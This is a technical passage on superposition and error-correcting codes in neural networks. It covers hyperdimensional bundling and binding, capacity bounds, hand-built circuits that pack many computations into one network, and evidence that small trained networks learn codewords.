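If a random half of the bundle's components drop to zero and the read-out still divides by 10,000, the signal falls to 0.5 and the noise to 0.07. If a random fifth of the components change sign instead, the signal falls to 0.6, because four fifths of it still counts in favour of the symbol and one fifth counts against it. The last two columns of the table give the expected number of wrong decisions when a decoder tests every symbol on a list, with its threshold halfway between the two possible scores.

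| Bundle of 100 items | Signal | Noise | Ratio | Wrong decisions, list of 1,000 | Wrong decisions, list of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.0003 | 0.3 |
| Half the components deleted | 0.5 | 0.07 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 200 |
| A fifth of the signs flipped | 0.6 | 0.10 | 6 | 1.4 | 1,400 |

These figures assume that the decoder lowers its threshold as the signal weakens. A decoder that kept its threshold at 0.5 after losing half the components would miss half of the stored items, even though the remaining components still contain the information needed to find them. As with the three averaged neurons in the first section, the read-out has to allow for the missing parts. A decoder can avoid this problem by choosing the highest score instead of using a threshold.

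### Averaging without copies

The last step of the test is an average, and it follows the same formula as an average over a population of neurons. After the decoder multiplies the bundle by a symbol's vector, each component is a separate, very noisy estimate of whether that symbol is present. Unlike in the neural population, each component of the bundle is a different mixture of all 100 items rather than a copy of the others, and multiplying the same 10,000 numbers by a different symbol's vector gives estimates for that symbol instead.

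Kanerva calls this representation holographic or holistic, because the information about each item is spread evenly over all the components. In the bundle, deleting the ten components that contribute most to an item lowers its score by only about 0.03. If each of 1,000 possible items instead had ten components of its own, deleting an item's ten components would remove it completely.

The averaging works because the vectors are random, so the interference is independent across components. If the vectors of two symbols have a correlation of 0.1, storing one adds 0.1 to the score of the other, and extra components do not reduce this. A bundle of ten symbols that each have this correlation with an absent symbol would make the absent one look present. Shared noise limits a population average in a similar way.

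The bundle is also much less robust to damage aimed at a particular item than to random damage. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, compare random noise with adversarial noise. In the worked example, random noise as large as the bundle lowers the ratio only to about 7, but an adversary can erase an item by subtracting its vector, which changes each component by just 1. Removing the roughly 5% of components that agree most strongly with an item reduces its score to zero, whereas losing a random 50% leaves the item easy to find.

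A network that stored its features in this way would therefore tolerate the ablation of many neurons, but ablating a feature's direction from the activations would delete that feature at once.

### Binding, order and clean-up

A bundle does not show which items belong together. The sum of "red", "circle", "blue" and "triangle" is the same whichever shape is red. *Binding* solves this by multiplying two vectors component by component. The product resembles neither vector, but multiplying it by either vector returns the other exactly.

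Kanerva uses binding to build a record of a person:

record = name × Mary + sex × female + birth year × 1966.

Multiplying the record by the vector for "birth year" turns the last term into the vector for 1966. The other two terms become products that match nothing on the list of symbols, so they act as noise.

For sequences, a third operation, *permutation*, shuffles a vector's components the same way each time. Shuffling an item once for each step since it arrived gives it a different vector at every position, so AAB and ABA no longer have the same sum. Frady and colleagues show that a simple recurrent network can do this if its connections shuffle the current activity at each step before the new input is added.

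Retrieving an item from a record or a sequence gives a noisy vector, so the scheme needs a *clean-up memory*, which stores every valid vector and finds the one nearest to the noisy input. In coding terms, it is a nearest-codeword decoder. Plate's simulations compared the input with each stored vector in turn. Plate thought Hopfield networks were a poor choice because of their low capacity.

Plate's own form of binding relies heavily on the clean-up. The operation, called *circular convolution*, multiplies every component of one vector by every component of the other, then sums the products along wrapped diagonals to give a vector of the original length. It has an exact inverse, but for most vectors that inverse amplifies the noise from other pairs in the same sum. Plate therefore prefers an approximate inverse, which handles that noise better but adds some of its own, even when the sum holds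 only one pair. As Plate puts it, the vectors are stored "with very poor fidelity", well enough to recognise but not to reconstruct. Three pairs drawn from 1,024 known items amount to slightly less than 60 bits, which 512 real numbers can hold comfortably.

In one simulation, Plate encoded "Mark ate the fish" in 512 components and asked who ate. The noisy answer had a similarity of 0.62 to Mark, 0.47 to John and 0.41 to Paul. The wrong names scored well because the vectors for people shared components for "person" and "being". Plate then nested the sentence inside another, "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". Extracting Mark directly from the longer sentence gave a similarity of 0.27, barely ahead of Paul at 0.23. The system could recover Mark as reliably as before if it first extracted the inner sentence and cleaned it up. As with the repeatedly encoded photographs in the previous section,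 correcting errors between steps keeps them from building up.

### How many items fit

The formula √(N/M) also gives the capacity. Suppose a decoder has to identify the item at one position of a sequence, from a list of D candidates. The right candidate has to outscore D − 1 wrong ones. Each comparison involves the noise in two scores, and the chance of losing it is roughly ½e^(−N/4M). Frady and colleagues add up these chances and obtain, when errors are rare,

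error ≈ ½ (D − 1) e^(−N/4M), or N ≈ 4M × [ln(D − 1) − ln(2 × error)].

| Items in the bundle | Candidates on the list | Error allowed per item | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1% | 4,300 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1% | 8,700 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 7,100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 6,200 |

Representing twice as many items at once takes twice as many components, but drawing them from a list of possible items a thousand times longer takes only about 64% more. The scheme therefore suits cases where only a few of a very large number of possible items are present at once. Superposition in trained networks works well under the same condition.

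Decoding every possible set of items with the same codebook requires many more components than decoding one set chosen in advance. The formula gives the error for typical bundles, but the error is higher for some sets, whose vectors all happen to be similar to the vector of the same absent item. Thomas and colleagues derive bounds for both cases. For sets of 100 items out of 1,000, about 10,000 components are enough to decode any one set, chosen in advance, with 99% probability. Their bound for decoding every possible set is about 1.5 million components, because it grows with the square of the number of items in the set. These are sufficient sizes, so fewer components might also work.

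The information per component is low if the decoder has to be reliable. Specifying which 100 of 1,000 items are present takes about 460 bits. The bundle in the worked example stores them in 10,000 whole numbers of more than four bits each, so its rate is about 1%. Keeping only the sign of each component raises the rate to nearly 5% and lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 10 to about 8. Frady and colleagues found that a bundle of letters can hold nearly 0.4 bits per neuron, but at that load the decoder gets many of the letters wrong. A single random vector can carry up to one bit per neuron. Adding vectors therefore reduces capacity, but it lets the decoder test for each item separately.

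### Linear codes and the cost of decoding

The bundle in the worked example is small compared with its decoder. A clean-up memory for a million symbols must store ten billion bits and compare the input with all of them. Raviv (2024), in *Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing*, reduces this requirement with linear codes, a standard tool of coding theory. A code is *linear* if multiplying any two of its codewords, in the +1 and −1 notation, gives another codeword, so a few basis vectors can generate the whole code. Twenty basis vectors generate about a million codewords, which reduces the memory's storage from ten billion bits to 200,000.

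Raviv shows that random linear codes do as well as ordinary random ones, even though their codewords are not fully independent of one another. Interference depends on whether every two codewords differ in close to half of their positions, and the bound on the probability that a random code fails to meet this condition is lower for linear codes.

The main benefit is in recovering the factors of a bound vector. Suppose a vector is the product of a colour, a shape and a position, each from a list of 1,000. With ordinary random vectors, checking every combination takes a billion comparisons. The usual shortcut, a *resonator network*, starts with an estimate of each factor and improves the estimates in turn, but Raviv knew of no proof that it always finds the answer.

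A linear code could represent four colours with two basis vectors, b₁ and b₂, and four shapes with another two, b₃ and b₄. If red is b₁ and a square is b₃ × b₄, then a red square is b₁ × b₃ × b₄. Solving linear equations identifies the basis vectors in this product, and b₁ then gives the colour while b₃ and b₄ give the shape. In Raviv's experiments, this normally took less than a second, while resonator networks often needed several minutes just to list the codewords. Linear equations also reduce the searching needed to find the items in a bundle, but don't eliminate it.

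But the equations only work on a noise-free vector. Raviv notes that a neural network trained to output such vectors would probably get some components wrong, and that a separate decoder would have to correct these errors first. Decoding a random linear code under noise is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Codes with sparse parity checks, like the one in Chaudhuri and Fiete's network, do have efficient decoders.

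### What carries over to trained networks

A layer in superposition adds feature directions as a bundle adds vectors, and its interference corresponds to the noise in the worked example. That noise calculation applies to a trained network only to the extent that its learned directions behave like random ones. Related features are the most likely exception. Kanerva describes word vectors built from text, in which "happy" and "glad" end up similar because they occur in similar contexts. This similarity helps a system treat related words alike, but it also causes interference that does not average out.

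Learned directions can also be better than random ones. Training can move apart the directions of two features that often occur together, and it can adjust the read-out to the remaining overlaps. Frady and colleagues show that when there are no more possible items than neurons, the best linear read-out removes most of the interference that simple matching leaves.

If a trained layer spread its features like a bundle, its signal-to-noise ratio after a random loss of neurons would scale with the square root of the fraction remaining. It would matter little which neurons were lost. A layer in which a few particular neurons were indispensable for a feature would not fit this pattern.

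A bigger difference is that a language model has no clean-up list between its layers. It has something like one at its output, where it compares its final activations with a stored vector for every possible next word. Once it has chosen a word, that word's input vector enters the next step free of noise. An MLP layer could do part of the clean-up if a neuron's incoming weights matched a feature, its threshold blocked weak scores, and its outgoing weights wrote a clean copy of the feature back. But with one neuron per feature, the layer could clean up only as many features as it had neurons, which is fewer than a network in superposition represents.

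Binding is easier to fit into an ordinary network. Plate points out that binding with a fixed vector is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix, which is what the connections between two layers do. A network could therefore learn to mark a word as the subject of a sentence, for example, without any special components.

Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, applied bundling and binding to the weights of a network instead of its activations. In their simplest version, each task k has a random key cₖ of +1s and −1s, and each layer multiplies its input x by the key before applying a weight matrix W that all the tasks share. We can think of W as a sum of separate matrices, each bound to its own key. The key for task k cancels itself out in one term of the sum and scrambles the rest:

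W(cₖ × x) = Wₖx + noise from the other models.

The noise stays small if the inputs vary in far fewer ways than they have components, as images do.

Cheung and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks in a row, each requiring the network to recognise handwritten digits after a different fixed shuffle of the pixels. An ordinary network mostly forgets earlier tasks as it learns new ones. By the end, its accuracy on the last ten tasks averaged 61.8%, compared with 97.6% for a network with random keys. In the largest networks, with 2,048 neurons per hidden layer, accuracy on the first task hardly changed while the network learned the other 49. Smaller networks forgot more, as expected if the models share a limited number of dimensions.

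These networks use their spare capacity to hold more models. Each new model adds noise to the others, which leaves less spare capacity to protect any one of them. The method also needs the right key and retrieves one model at a time. Running many circuits at once is harder because each circuit's output interferes with the rest at every layer.

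## Packing many circuits into one network: redundancy against interference

Interference matters at every layer of a network that computes on overlapping features, whereas in a network that only stores them it matters once, when a decoder reads them. Each layer reads its inputs with small errors, and its outputs also overlap, so the next layer receives the old errors along with new ones. If every layer doubled the errors it received, a 1% error would exceed the signal after seven layers.

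*Computation in superposition* means computing more functions than a layer has neurons, on features that overlap. To do this over many layers, a network has to remove errors along the way, as Plate's system did when it cleaned up the inner sentence before searching it. Researchers have worked out several ways to do this by hand. Their constructions show what is possible and how much redundancy it takes, but they are not evidence of what training produces. However, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a small trained network that also gives each feature a codeword spread over several neurons.

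### Computing every pairwise AND

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that has to compute, for every pair of features, whether both are on. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0). A single neuron can handle one pair by computing ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. This method needs one neuron per pair, which is 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

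Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and sets its threshold so that it fires when at least two of those features are on. A decoder reads the AND of two features by averaging all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron has a 5% chance of connecting to any given feature. Each neuron then connects to about 50 features, which form about 1,225 pairs, and each pair is covered by about 25 neurons. The read-out for a pair is the average output of its 25 neurons. If both features of the pair are on and all others are off, all 25 neurons output 1, so the read-out is 1. If only one of the two is on, together with some third feature, only the neurons that also connect to the third feature fire. On average that is about one in twenty, so the read-out is about 0.05 instead of 0. The 25 neurons work like the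 copies in a repetition code, except that each also covers more than a thousand other pairs.

If the input features do not overlap, the number of neurons needed grows very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of features, m. Overlapping features need more neurons, and the abstract gives a width of about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. One of the theorems shows that a single layer needs only about √m neurons, but the larger figure applies to deep networks.

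These results require every feature's read-out to be within a small, fixed error of 0 or 1. Research on networks often requires only that a flat boundary separate activations with the feature from those without it. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can both meet this weaker condition even though no single MLP layer, however wide, makes their AND separable by a flat boundary. This is because some activations may lie arbitrarily close to a feature's boundary, and a layer cannot turn an arbitrarily small difference into a definite one. Codewords need a gap between them for much the same reason.

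### Layers that correct errors

Hänni and colleagues insert layers that only correct errors between the layers that compute ANDs. A correction layer reads every feature from the old representation, with some error, and writes it into a new one as a pattern of +1s and −1s on a random set of neurons. When few features are on at once, each pattern covers about √n of the layer's n neurons. The layer then rounds the total on each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function built from several ReLUs. Rounding removes any error smaller than 1/3.

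We can work out how many features this method can handle. Each neuron receives the readings of about m/√n features, nearly all of which are off. Each reading has an error of about 1/√n with a random sign, so the errors on one neuron add up to about

√(m/√n) × 1/√n = √(m/n^1.5).

In a layer of a million neurons with ten million features, each neuron receives about 10,000 readings with errors of about 0.001. Together these errors come to about 0.1, and rounding removes nearly all of it. With a billion features the total would be about 1, and rounding would often give the wrong number. The number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to n^1.5, where n is the number of neurons, so m features need about m^(2/3) neurons. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also attributes this exponent to the size of error the correction step tolerates.

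Some errors remain because the total from three or more active features sharing a neuron can fall outside the range of the staircase, and because the new patterns overlap slightly. Both effects are small when few features are active. A network of depth 2L that alternates the two kinds of layer can carry out L successive steps of logic on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Without the correction layers, the errors could grow exponentially with depth.

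An MLP layer with one neuron per feature can clean up only as many features as it has neurons. A correction layer avoids this limit because it rounds each neuron's value rather than each feature's. But it works only for features with a few permitted values. If a feature can take any value between 0 and 1, nothing distinguishes a correct 0.37 from a corrupted 0.35. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that features in real networks may well be continuous.

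A network with such layers should barely respond to small disturbances of its activations. Hänni and colleagues cite an observation of this behavior in the language model GPT-2 as weak evidence for error correction.

### A limit set by the number of weights

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that no construction can do much better. They start from the fact that networks with the same architecture can perform different tasks only if their parameters differ, so the parameters must have at least as many possible settings as there are tasks.

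One task is to put a set of features into a given order. A million features have 1,000,000! possible orders, and specifying one of them takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per parameter, the network needs at least 2.3 million parameters, about as many as in a square weight matrix for 1,500 neurons. In general, a layer of n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, but the number it can store may grow exponentially with n.

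Allowing a network to give wrong answers on some inputs does not let it use far fewer parameters. Adler and Shavit show this by treating the tasks as an error-correcting code. Each task is a codeword, each possible input is a position in it, and the correct answer for that input is the symbol in that position. They select tasks so that any two have different answers on more than twice as many inputs as the network may get wrong. By the distance rule, the network's answers then identify a single task despite the mistakes, so its parameters must still distinguish all the selected tasks.

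They also construct a network that comes close to the limit, computing m′ ANDs without error using about √m′ × log m′ neurons. In the simplest version, each AND has its own random set of neurons, connected to both of its input features. These neurons fire only when both inputs are on. A decoder averages over the set, and a threshold turns the result back into an exact 0 or 1. Shi and colleagues point out that because recovery is exact, such layers can be stacked without accumulating error.

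This efficiency holds only when very few features are active, since the width grows exponentially with their number. Features that take part in many ANDs also need a different method, closer to that of Hänni and colleagues, because the sets for different ANDs would otherwise interfere too much.

### Copying small circuits into a large network

The same ideas extend from single ANDs to whole *circuits*, small networks that each perform their own task. Suppose we want to fit T circuits, each with d neurons per layer, into a large network with D neurons per layer. D is less than Td, so the circuits can't all have their own neurons. On any input, only z of the circuits are active, where z is much smaller than T. The others receive zeros and should output zeros.

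The construction assigns circuit neurons to network neurons in three steps:

1. It divides the D network neurons into d blocks of D/d. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit are often active together, and this keeps them from interfering with one another.
2. It copies each circuit neuron onto S network neurons within its block. Two neurons from different circuits may share at most one network neuron.
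3. To read a circuit neuron, the next layer averages its S copies.

Evenly spaced neurons satisfy the sharing rule. With S = 6, for example, one circuit might use every 7th neuron and another every 11th. If they shared two neurons, the distance between those two would be a multiple of both 7 and 11, so at least 77. But the first circuit spans 35 places and the second 55, so they share at most one neuron.

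The rule also limits the number of circuits. Six copies form 15 pairs of network neurons, and no other circuit can use any of those pairs. A block of 250 neurons contains 31,125 pairs, so it has room for at most 2,075 circuits.

### What the copies protect against

Suppose one circuit is active and one of its neurons has the value 1. Each of that neuron's S copies then also has the value 1. An inactive circuit, which should read 0, averages its own S neurons. It reads 1/S if it shares one neuron with the active circuit and 0 if it shares none. One active circuit can therefore cause a false reading of at most 1/S of its signal.

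The typical false reading is different. The active circuit occupies S of the D/d neurons in the block, so each of the inactive circuit's S neurons has a probability of Sd/D of being one of them. The probability of a shared neuron is then about S²d/D, and the mean square of the false reading is

(S²d/D) × (1/S)² = d/D.

The number of copies cancels out. The table shows this for a block of 250 neurons.

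| Copies of each neuron (S) | Chance of a shared neuron | False reading if they share one | Mean square | Most circuits the sharing rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1 | 0.004 | no limit |
| 3 | 3.6% | 0.33 | 0.004 | 10,375 |
| 6 | 14.4% | 0.17 | 0.004 | 2,075 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.004 | 691 |

In an ordinary repetition code, averaging more copies reduces the noise because each copy is an additional symbol. In a network with a fixed number of neurons, extra copies must share neurons with other circuits. Each circuit then collides with more of the others, which exactly offsets the benefit of averaging, though errors become small and frequent instead of large and rare.

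This is still useful because a threshold can block small errors but not large ones. Suppose each circuit ignores any input below 0.25. Without copies, a single shared neuron produces a false reading of 1, which switches on a circuit that should be off. With six copies, the false reading is 0.17, and the threshold removes it. With S copies and z active circuits, an inactive circuit might share a neuron with every active one and get a false reading of z/S, so S has to be well above z.

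### How errors pass from layer to layer

The error in a circuit has three sources. The first is the *overlap error* just described, which comes from the correct signals of active circuits. With z active circuits, its mean square in an inactive circuit is zd/D.

The second source, the *propagation error*, appears only from the second layer onwards. The weights of an inactive circuit are still part of the network, and they act on whatever false reading the circuit receives. The result lands on the circuit's neurons in the next layer, some of which also belong to active circuits. Each of the T circuits can contribute, with a mean square of zd/D in its own reading, of which a share d/D reaches a given active circuit. The total is

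T × (zd/D) × (d/D) = zTd²/D².

This error is usually the largest because it depends on the total number of circuits, not just the number in use. It does not occur in a toy network with a single computing layer, so training does not push such a network to suppress it.

The third source of error is interference that switches a neuron on when it should be off, or off when it should be on. This adds nothing to the estimate, because the formulas for the other two errors already use the worse case for such neurons.

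The calculation depends on thresholds that stop noise from passing through inactive circuits. If noise could pass through every neuron, each layer would multiply its mean square by Td/D, the number of circuit neurons per network neuron. This ratio is greater than 1 whenever there is superposition, so the noise would soon overwhelm the signal. With thresholds, a network neuron used only by inactive circuits outputs zero as long as the noise is small, so noise can pass only through the neurons of active circuits. The error in inactive circuits then stays constant throughout the network, and each layer adds about zTd²/D² to the mean square error in active circuits.

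The neurons of an active circuit have to let its signal through, and noise gets through with it. Each circuit should therefore use only a small share of the network's neurons. An earlier version of the construction, from 2024, also met this condition, but it passed results between layers through a residual stream in which each circuit had its own random set of directions. These directions overlapped slightly with those of every other circuit. The error estimate was correct for one layer, but the errors would have grown too large over several layers.

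The corrected version also reassigns the neurons at every layer, so that the same circuits do not share neurons throughout the network. Otherwise a circuit's errors would be correlated across layers and build up faster.

### Capacity for computing and for storing

For the typical error to stay small, zTd²/D² has to be well below 1, which allows about D²/(zd²) circuits. Making every combination of active circuits work is harder. There are roughly T^z combinations, and the largest of that many random errors has a variance about z log T times the typical one. Ignoring the logarithm, the capacity falls to

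T ≈ D²/(z²d²).

A circuit has about d² weights per layer and the network has D², so the circuits together cannot have more weights than the network. The 2024 version reached the same general conclusion despite its mistake, and that conclusion agrees with the limit Adler and Shavit derived by counting bits. If the network only had to store the values of the circuits' neurons, without computing with them, its capacity would grow exponentially with D/(zd).

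A test of the construction used a network with hand-set weights. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle at every layer, but only if an on-off signal was on. Each circuit used two neurons for the vector and two for the signal. A step function reset the signal to 0 if it was below 0.25 and to 1 if it was above 0.75. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and six copies of each circuit neuron, and it held 557 circuits, the most the spacing method could fit.

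| 1,000 neurons per layer, circuits of width 4, one active at a time | Number of circuits |
|---|---|
| Each circuit has its own neurons | 250 |
| Hand-built network | 557 |
| Capacity formula for computing | 62,500 |
| Capacity formula for storing | about 10 trillion |

The two formulas ignore constants, and the one for computing also ignores logarithms, so they describe how capacity grows rather than what a network of this size can achieve. Even with 557 circuits, the network worked for only a few layers. With one circuit active, the average result was better than a blind guess for four of the five rotations. The least accurate circuit worked for two rotations with one circuit active and for one rotation with two active. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation.

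The theory predicted a mean square error below 0.05 after five rotations with one circuit active, but the measured error was more than twenty times as large. The prediction assumes that noise never switches on the neurons of inactive circuits. But it did switch on a few, and these let through more noise, which switched on others. This cascade, which the researchers call a "seizure", began in the on-off signals of inactive circuits.

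Extra layers that only correct errors might prevent these cascades, but they could not correct the rotating vectors unless the angles were limited to a fixed set. The researchers doubt that many more circuits would fit into a network of this size. They suspect that language models hold far fewer independent circuits than the theoretical limit, and that many memorised facts share machinery.

### Zero error with one active circuit

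If only one circuit is active at a time, a network can hold the full D²/d² circuits without error or copies. The construction divides each layer into D/d blocks of d neurons and identifies each circuit by a pair of blocks, i and j. The input arrives in block i, together with labels for both blocks. The label for j puts a large negative bias on all other blocks, which keeps those blocks at zero. The weights from block i to block j belong to this circuit alone, so block j computes the circuit's first layer exactly. The next layer sends the result back to block i in the same way, and the signal alternates between the two blocks until the circuit finishes.

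With 1,024 neurons and circuits of width 8, there are 128 blocks and therefore 16,384 pairs. A test with 16,384 random circuits worked for a single layer, using 256 extra neurons for the labels. A more compact form of the labels would need only 135 extra neurons.

This scheme has no interference to correct because all the other blocks are inactive. If two circuits were active, the first circuit's input would also pass through the weights leading from its block to the second circuit's target block and corrupt the second circuit's result. The number of weights therefore limits how many circuits a network can hold, and running several at once requires redundancy.

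### Rate and decoder

If we treat a circuit's on-off signal as a pattern of six ones among a block's 250 neurons, the sharing rule means that any two patterns share at most one position, so they differ in at least ten. With this code distance, a decoder that picks the nearest pattern can correct any four errors. The block's 557 patterns carry about nine bits, a rate of 3.6%. The rate falls towards zero in larger blocks because the number of patterns grows at most with the square of the block's size, so doubling the block adds only about two bits.

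The network's decoder cannot make full use of this distance. Suppose circuit A is on, circuit B shares one neuron with it, and four of B's other neurons fire by mistake. The pattern of activity differs from A's codeword in four positions and from B's in six, so a nearest-codeword decoder would choose A. But the network applies each circuit's threshold to the average of that circuit's six neurons alone. Five of B's six are firing, so B's average is 0.83 and the step function switches B fully on too. The Hopfield network with a Hamming code failed for a similar reason.

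The copies give some protection against the loss of a neuron. If an active circuit loses one of the six neurons for its on-off signal, the average falls to 0.83 and the step function restores it to 1. But nothing restores the rotating vector if one of its copies is missing, so the error passes to later layers.

Deleting a neuron from this network would usually have no effect, even if the network had no error correction. Each neuron serves about 13 of the 557 circuits, so with one circuit active at a time, it is in use on only 2.4% of inputs. Removing it makes no difference on the other inputs, as long as the thresholds keep the noise down.

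### Typical and worst-case inputs

In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated precisely how wide a layer has to be for reliable read-outs. In their model, a layer of n neurons stores m on-off features, k of which are on, along random directions. For every pair of features, a read-out unit adds the two readings and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold between 1 and 2.

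The required width depends on how reliability is defined. When m is vastly larger than k and the threshold is 1.5, the probability that every output is correct approaches 1 once n exceeds about 8k ln m. For the *expected number* of wrong outputs to approach zero, n has to be twice as large, about 16k ln m. A threshold close to 2 reduces both widths to a quarter, about 2k ln m and 4k ln m, because it doubles the error that pairs with one active feature can tolerate. The readings of these pairs should add up to 1, and they vastly outnumber pairs with two active features.

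The two criteria differ because many pairs share the same reading. If one active feature has an unusually high reading, it can cause errors in a huge number of pairs at once. In one simulation with 1,024 active features and an enormous number of inactive ones, all 4,096 random trials were free of errors. Yet the expected number of errors per trial was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹, because in extremely rare trials a vast number of outputs fail together. An average error count can therefore misrepresent how a network usually performs.

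This random arrangement stores information nearly as well as a good code. Specifying which k features are on takes about k log₂ m bits when m is very large, so at the smallest of these widths the layer holds about 0.7 bits per neuron, regardless of its size. Li and colleagues take part of their analysis from *sparse superposition codes*, error-correcting codes whose codewords are also sums of a few random vectors.

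The same formulas give the layer's tolerance for random damage. Deleting half the neurons at random leaves another random arrangement, half as wide. A layer twice the required width can therefore lose half its neurons and still work, provided the read-out thresholds drop in proportion. A layer at the minimum width has no neurons to spare, because it needs all its redundancy to overcome interference between its circuits.

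However, these widths do not include the decoder, which has a separate unit for every pair. For a million features, that is about 500 billion units. When a network packs circuits, the next layer has to decode all of them with only D neurons.

The guarantees also assume that the active features are chosen at random. The false signals from random features partly cancel, and their total grows with √k. Someone who knew the directions could choose k features that all push the same reading upwards, making the total grow in proportion to k. The layer's width has to grow with the square of the interference, so Li and colleagues find that protection against every possible selection takes a width proportional to k² ln m instead of k ln m. With 100 active features, that makes the layer roughly 100 times as wide, apart from constant factors. Thomas and colleagues' bound for decoding every possible set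 of hyperdimensional vectors also contains a factor of k².

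## Do small trained networks learn codewords?

The constructions in the previous section have hand-set weights, so they don't show whether training finds anything similar. Researchers have looked for codewords in trained networks small enough to examine every weight, and have found them in several. Whether a network learns codewords depends on the task and on how training scores errors, and one prominent early example turned out not to be a case of codewords.

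### A false start

In 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed the most closely studied task, to test methods for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The input is a list of 100 numbers, or features, most of them zero and the rest drawn evenly from −1 to 1. The network has to apply a ReLU to each number, but it has only 50 ReLU neurons. A naive solution gives 50 of the features a neuron each and ignores the others. Ignoring an active feature gives an average squared error of 1/6, so ignoring half the features gives an average of 1/12, or 0.083, per active feature. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 features alike, so it seemed to be computing all of them in superposition.

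Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is probably not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a side effect of the design. The inputs also bypassed the neurons through a residual stream, where each had its own random direction. These directions overlapped slightly, so reading one input back also picked up small amounts of the others. The correct answers contained no such leakage, so the 50 neurons had to cancel it as well as compute the ReLUs. The required corrections form a 100 × 100 table called the *mixing matrix*.

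Without the mixing matrix, the network never beat the naive solution. As the researchers scaled the matrix up from zero, the error at first fell almost in proportion. To test whether the matrix merely helped training find a good solution that would work without it, they trained a network with the matrix, then removed it and continued training. The error immediately rose to the naive level or above.

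The extra task probably lowers the error because the corrections strengthen the required output along about half of the directions in the input space and weaken it along the rest. Fifty neurons can cover the strengthened half, and doing so leaves out less than half of the original task. The learned weights lay mostly in the strengthened half. Bhagat and colleagues also beat the naive error without training, using weights derived from the mixing matrix alone, but they did not fully work out how the trained network operates.

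### A loss that favours codewords

A commenter on their post suggested a loss function that penalizes large errors more heavily. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who had also worked on the earlier critique, tried this in July 2026 in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing matrix, and trained on the average fourth power of the error instead of the average square. On average, two of the 100 inputs were active at a time.

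With squared error, the network still learned half of the 100 features and dropped the rest. With the error raised to the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well. Every other exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly across the features.

The difference comes from how heavily each loss penalizes a few large errors compared with many small ones. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1 if we square the errors, but a hundred times as much if we take the fourth power. In the previous section's construction, copying a neuron S times leaves the mean square of the false readings unchanged, but their mean fourth power falls in proportion to 1/S², so six copies reduce it by a factor of 36.

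*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* repeated the comparison with one active input on average. The mean squared error was 0.00083 for the network trained on squared error and 0.00119 for the one trained on fourth powers. Dropping half of the features therefore gives a lower squared error, so the network trained on squared error had not simply missed a better solution.

### Codewords of five to seven neurons

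The input weights in the fourth-power network fall into two groups, one near 0.34 and one near −0.02. Each feature's codeword is the set of neurons that receive a large weight from it. Codewords contain 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

To check that these sets identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took every pair of codewords of equal length and moved the activations that one feature produced onto the neurons of the other feature's codeword. The second feature then had the largest output in 100% of cases. Which feature has the largest output therefore depends on which neurons are active, not on their exact activations.

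The output layer is close to the *pseudoinverse* of the input weights, which is the linear map that comes nearest to undoing them. It computes each feature mainly from the neurons in that feature's codeword. Its outputs are only about 81% of the correct values, but scaling them down this way reduces interference.

The researchers could describe nearly all of this with the list of codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the decoder. They then replaced the learned codewords with designed ones.

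| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Learned codewords and three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords of 5 neurons, equal use of neurons, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Random codewords of 5 neurons, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Random codewords of 5 neurons | 1.90 |
| Half of the features exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

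Even random codewords remove most of the naive solution's loss. Reducing the overlaps between codewords lowers the loss further, but beyond that the choice of codewords hardly matters.

The length of the codewords is also consistent with a packing limit. If no two codewords may share more than one neuron, each pair of neurons can appear in only one codeword, as in the previous section. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs. A hundred codewords of five neurons use 1,000 of these pairs, but a hundred codewords of six would need 1,500. The learned codewords average about 5.5 neurons, so they are roughly as long as they can be before some must share two or more neurons. Any redundancy in them is therefore closely tied to keeping interference small.

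This network has a single hidden layer. The researchers found a similarly even spread of errors in a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, but did not check it for codewords. They leave open whether deeper networks would learn error-correcting layers like those of Hänni and colleagues.

### A network that learned a Bloom filter

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, also found codewords, using the kind of loss that language models train on. This loss measures how far a predicted probability distribution is from the correct one, rather than using fourth powers.

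A *Bloom filter* stores a set of items in a row of bits. Each possible item has a few positions in the row, and storing an item switches its positions on. An item passes the test for membership if all its positions are on. Stored items always pass, and an item that was not stored passes only if the stored items have together switched on all its positions.

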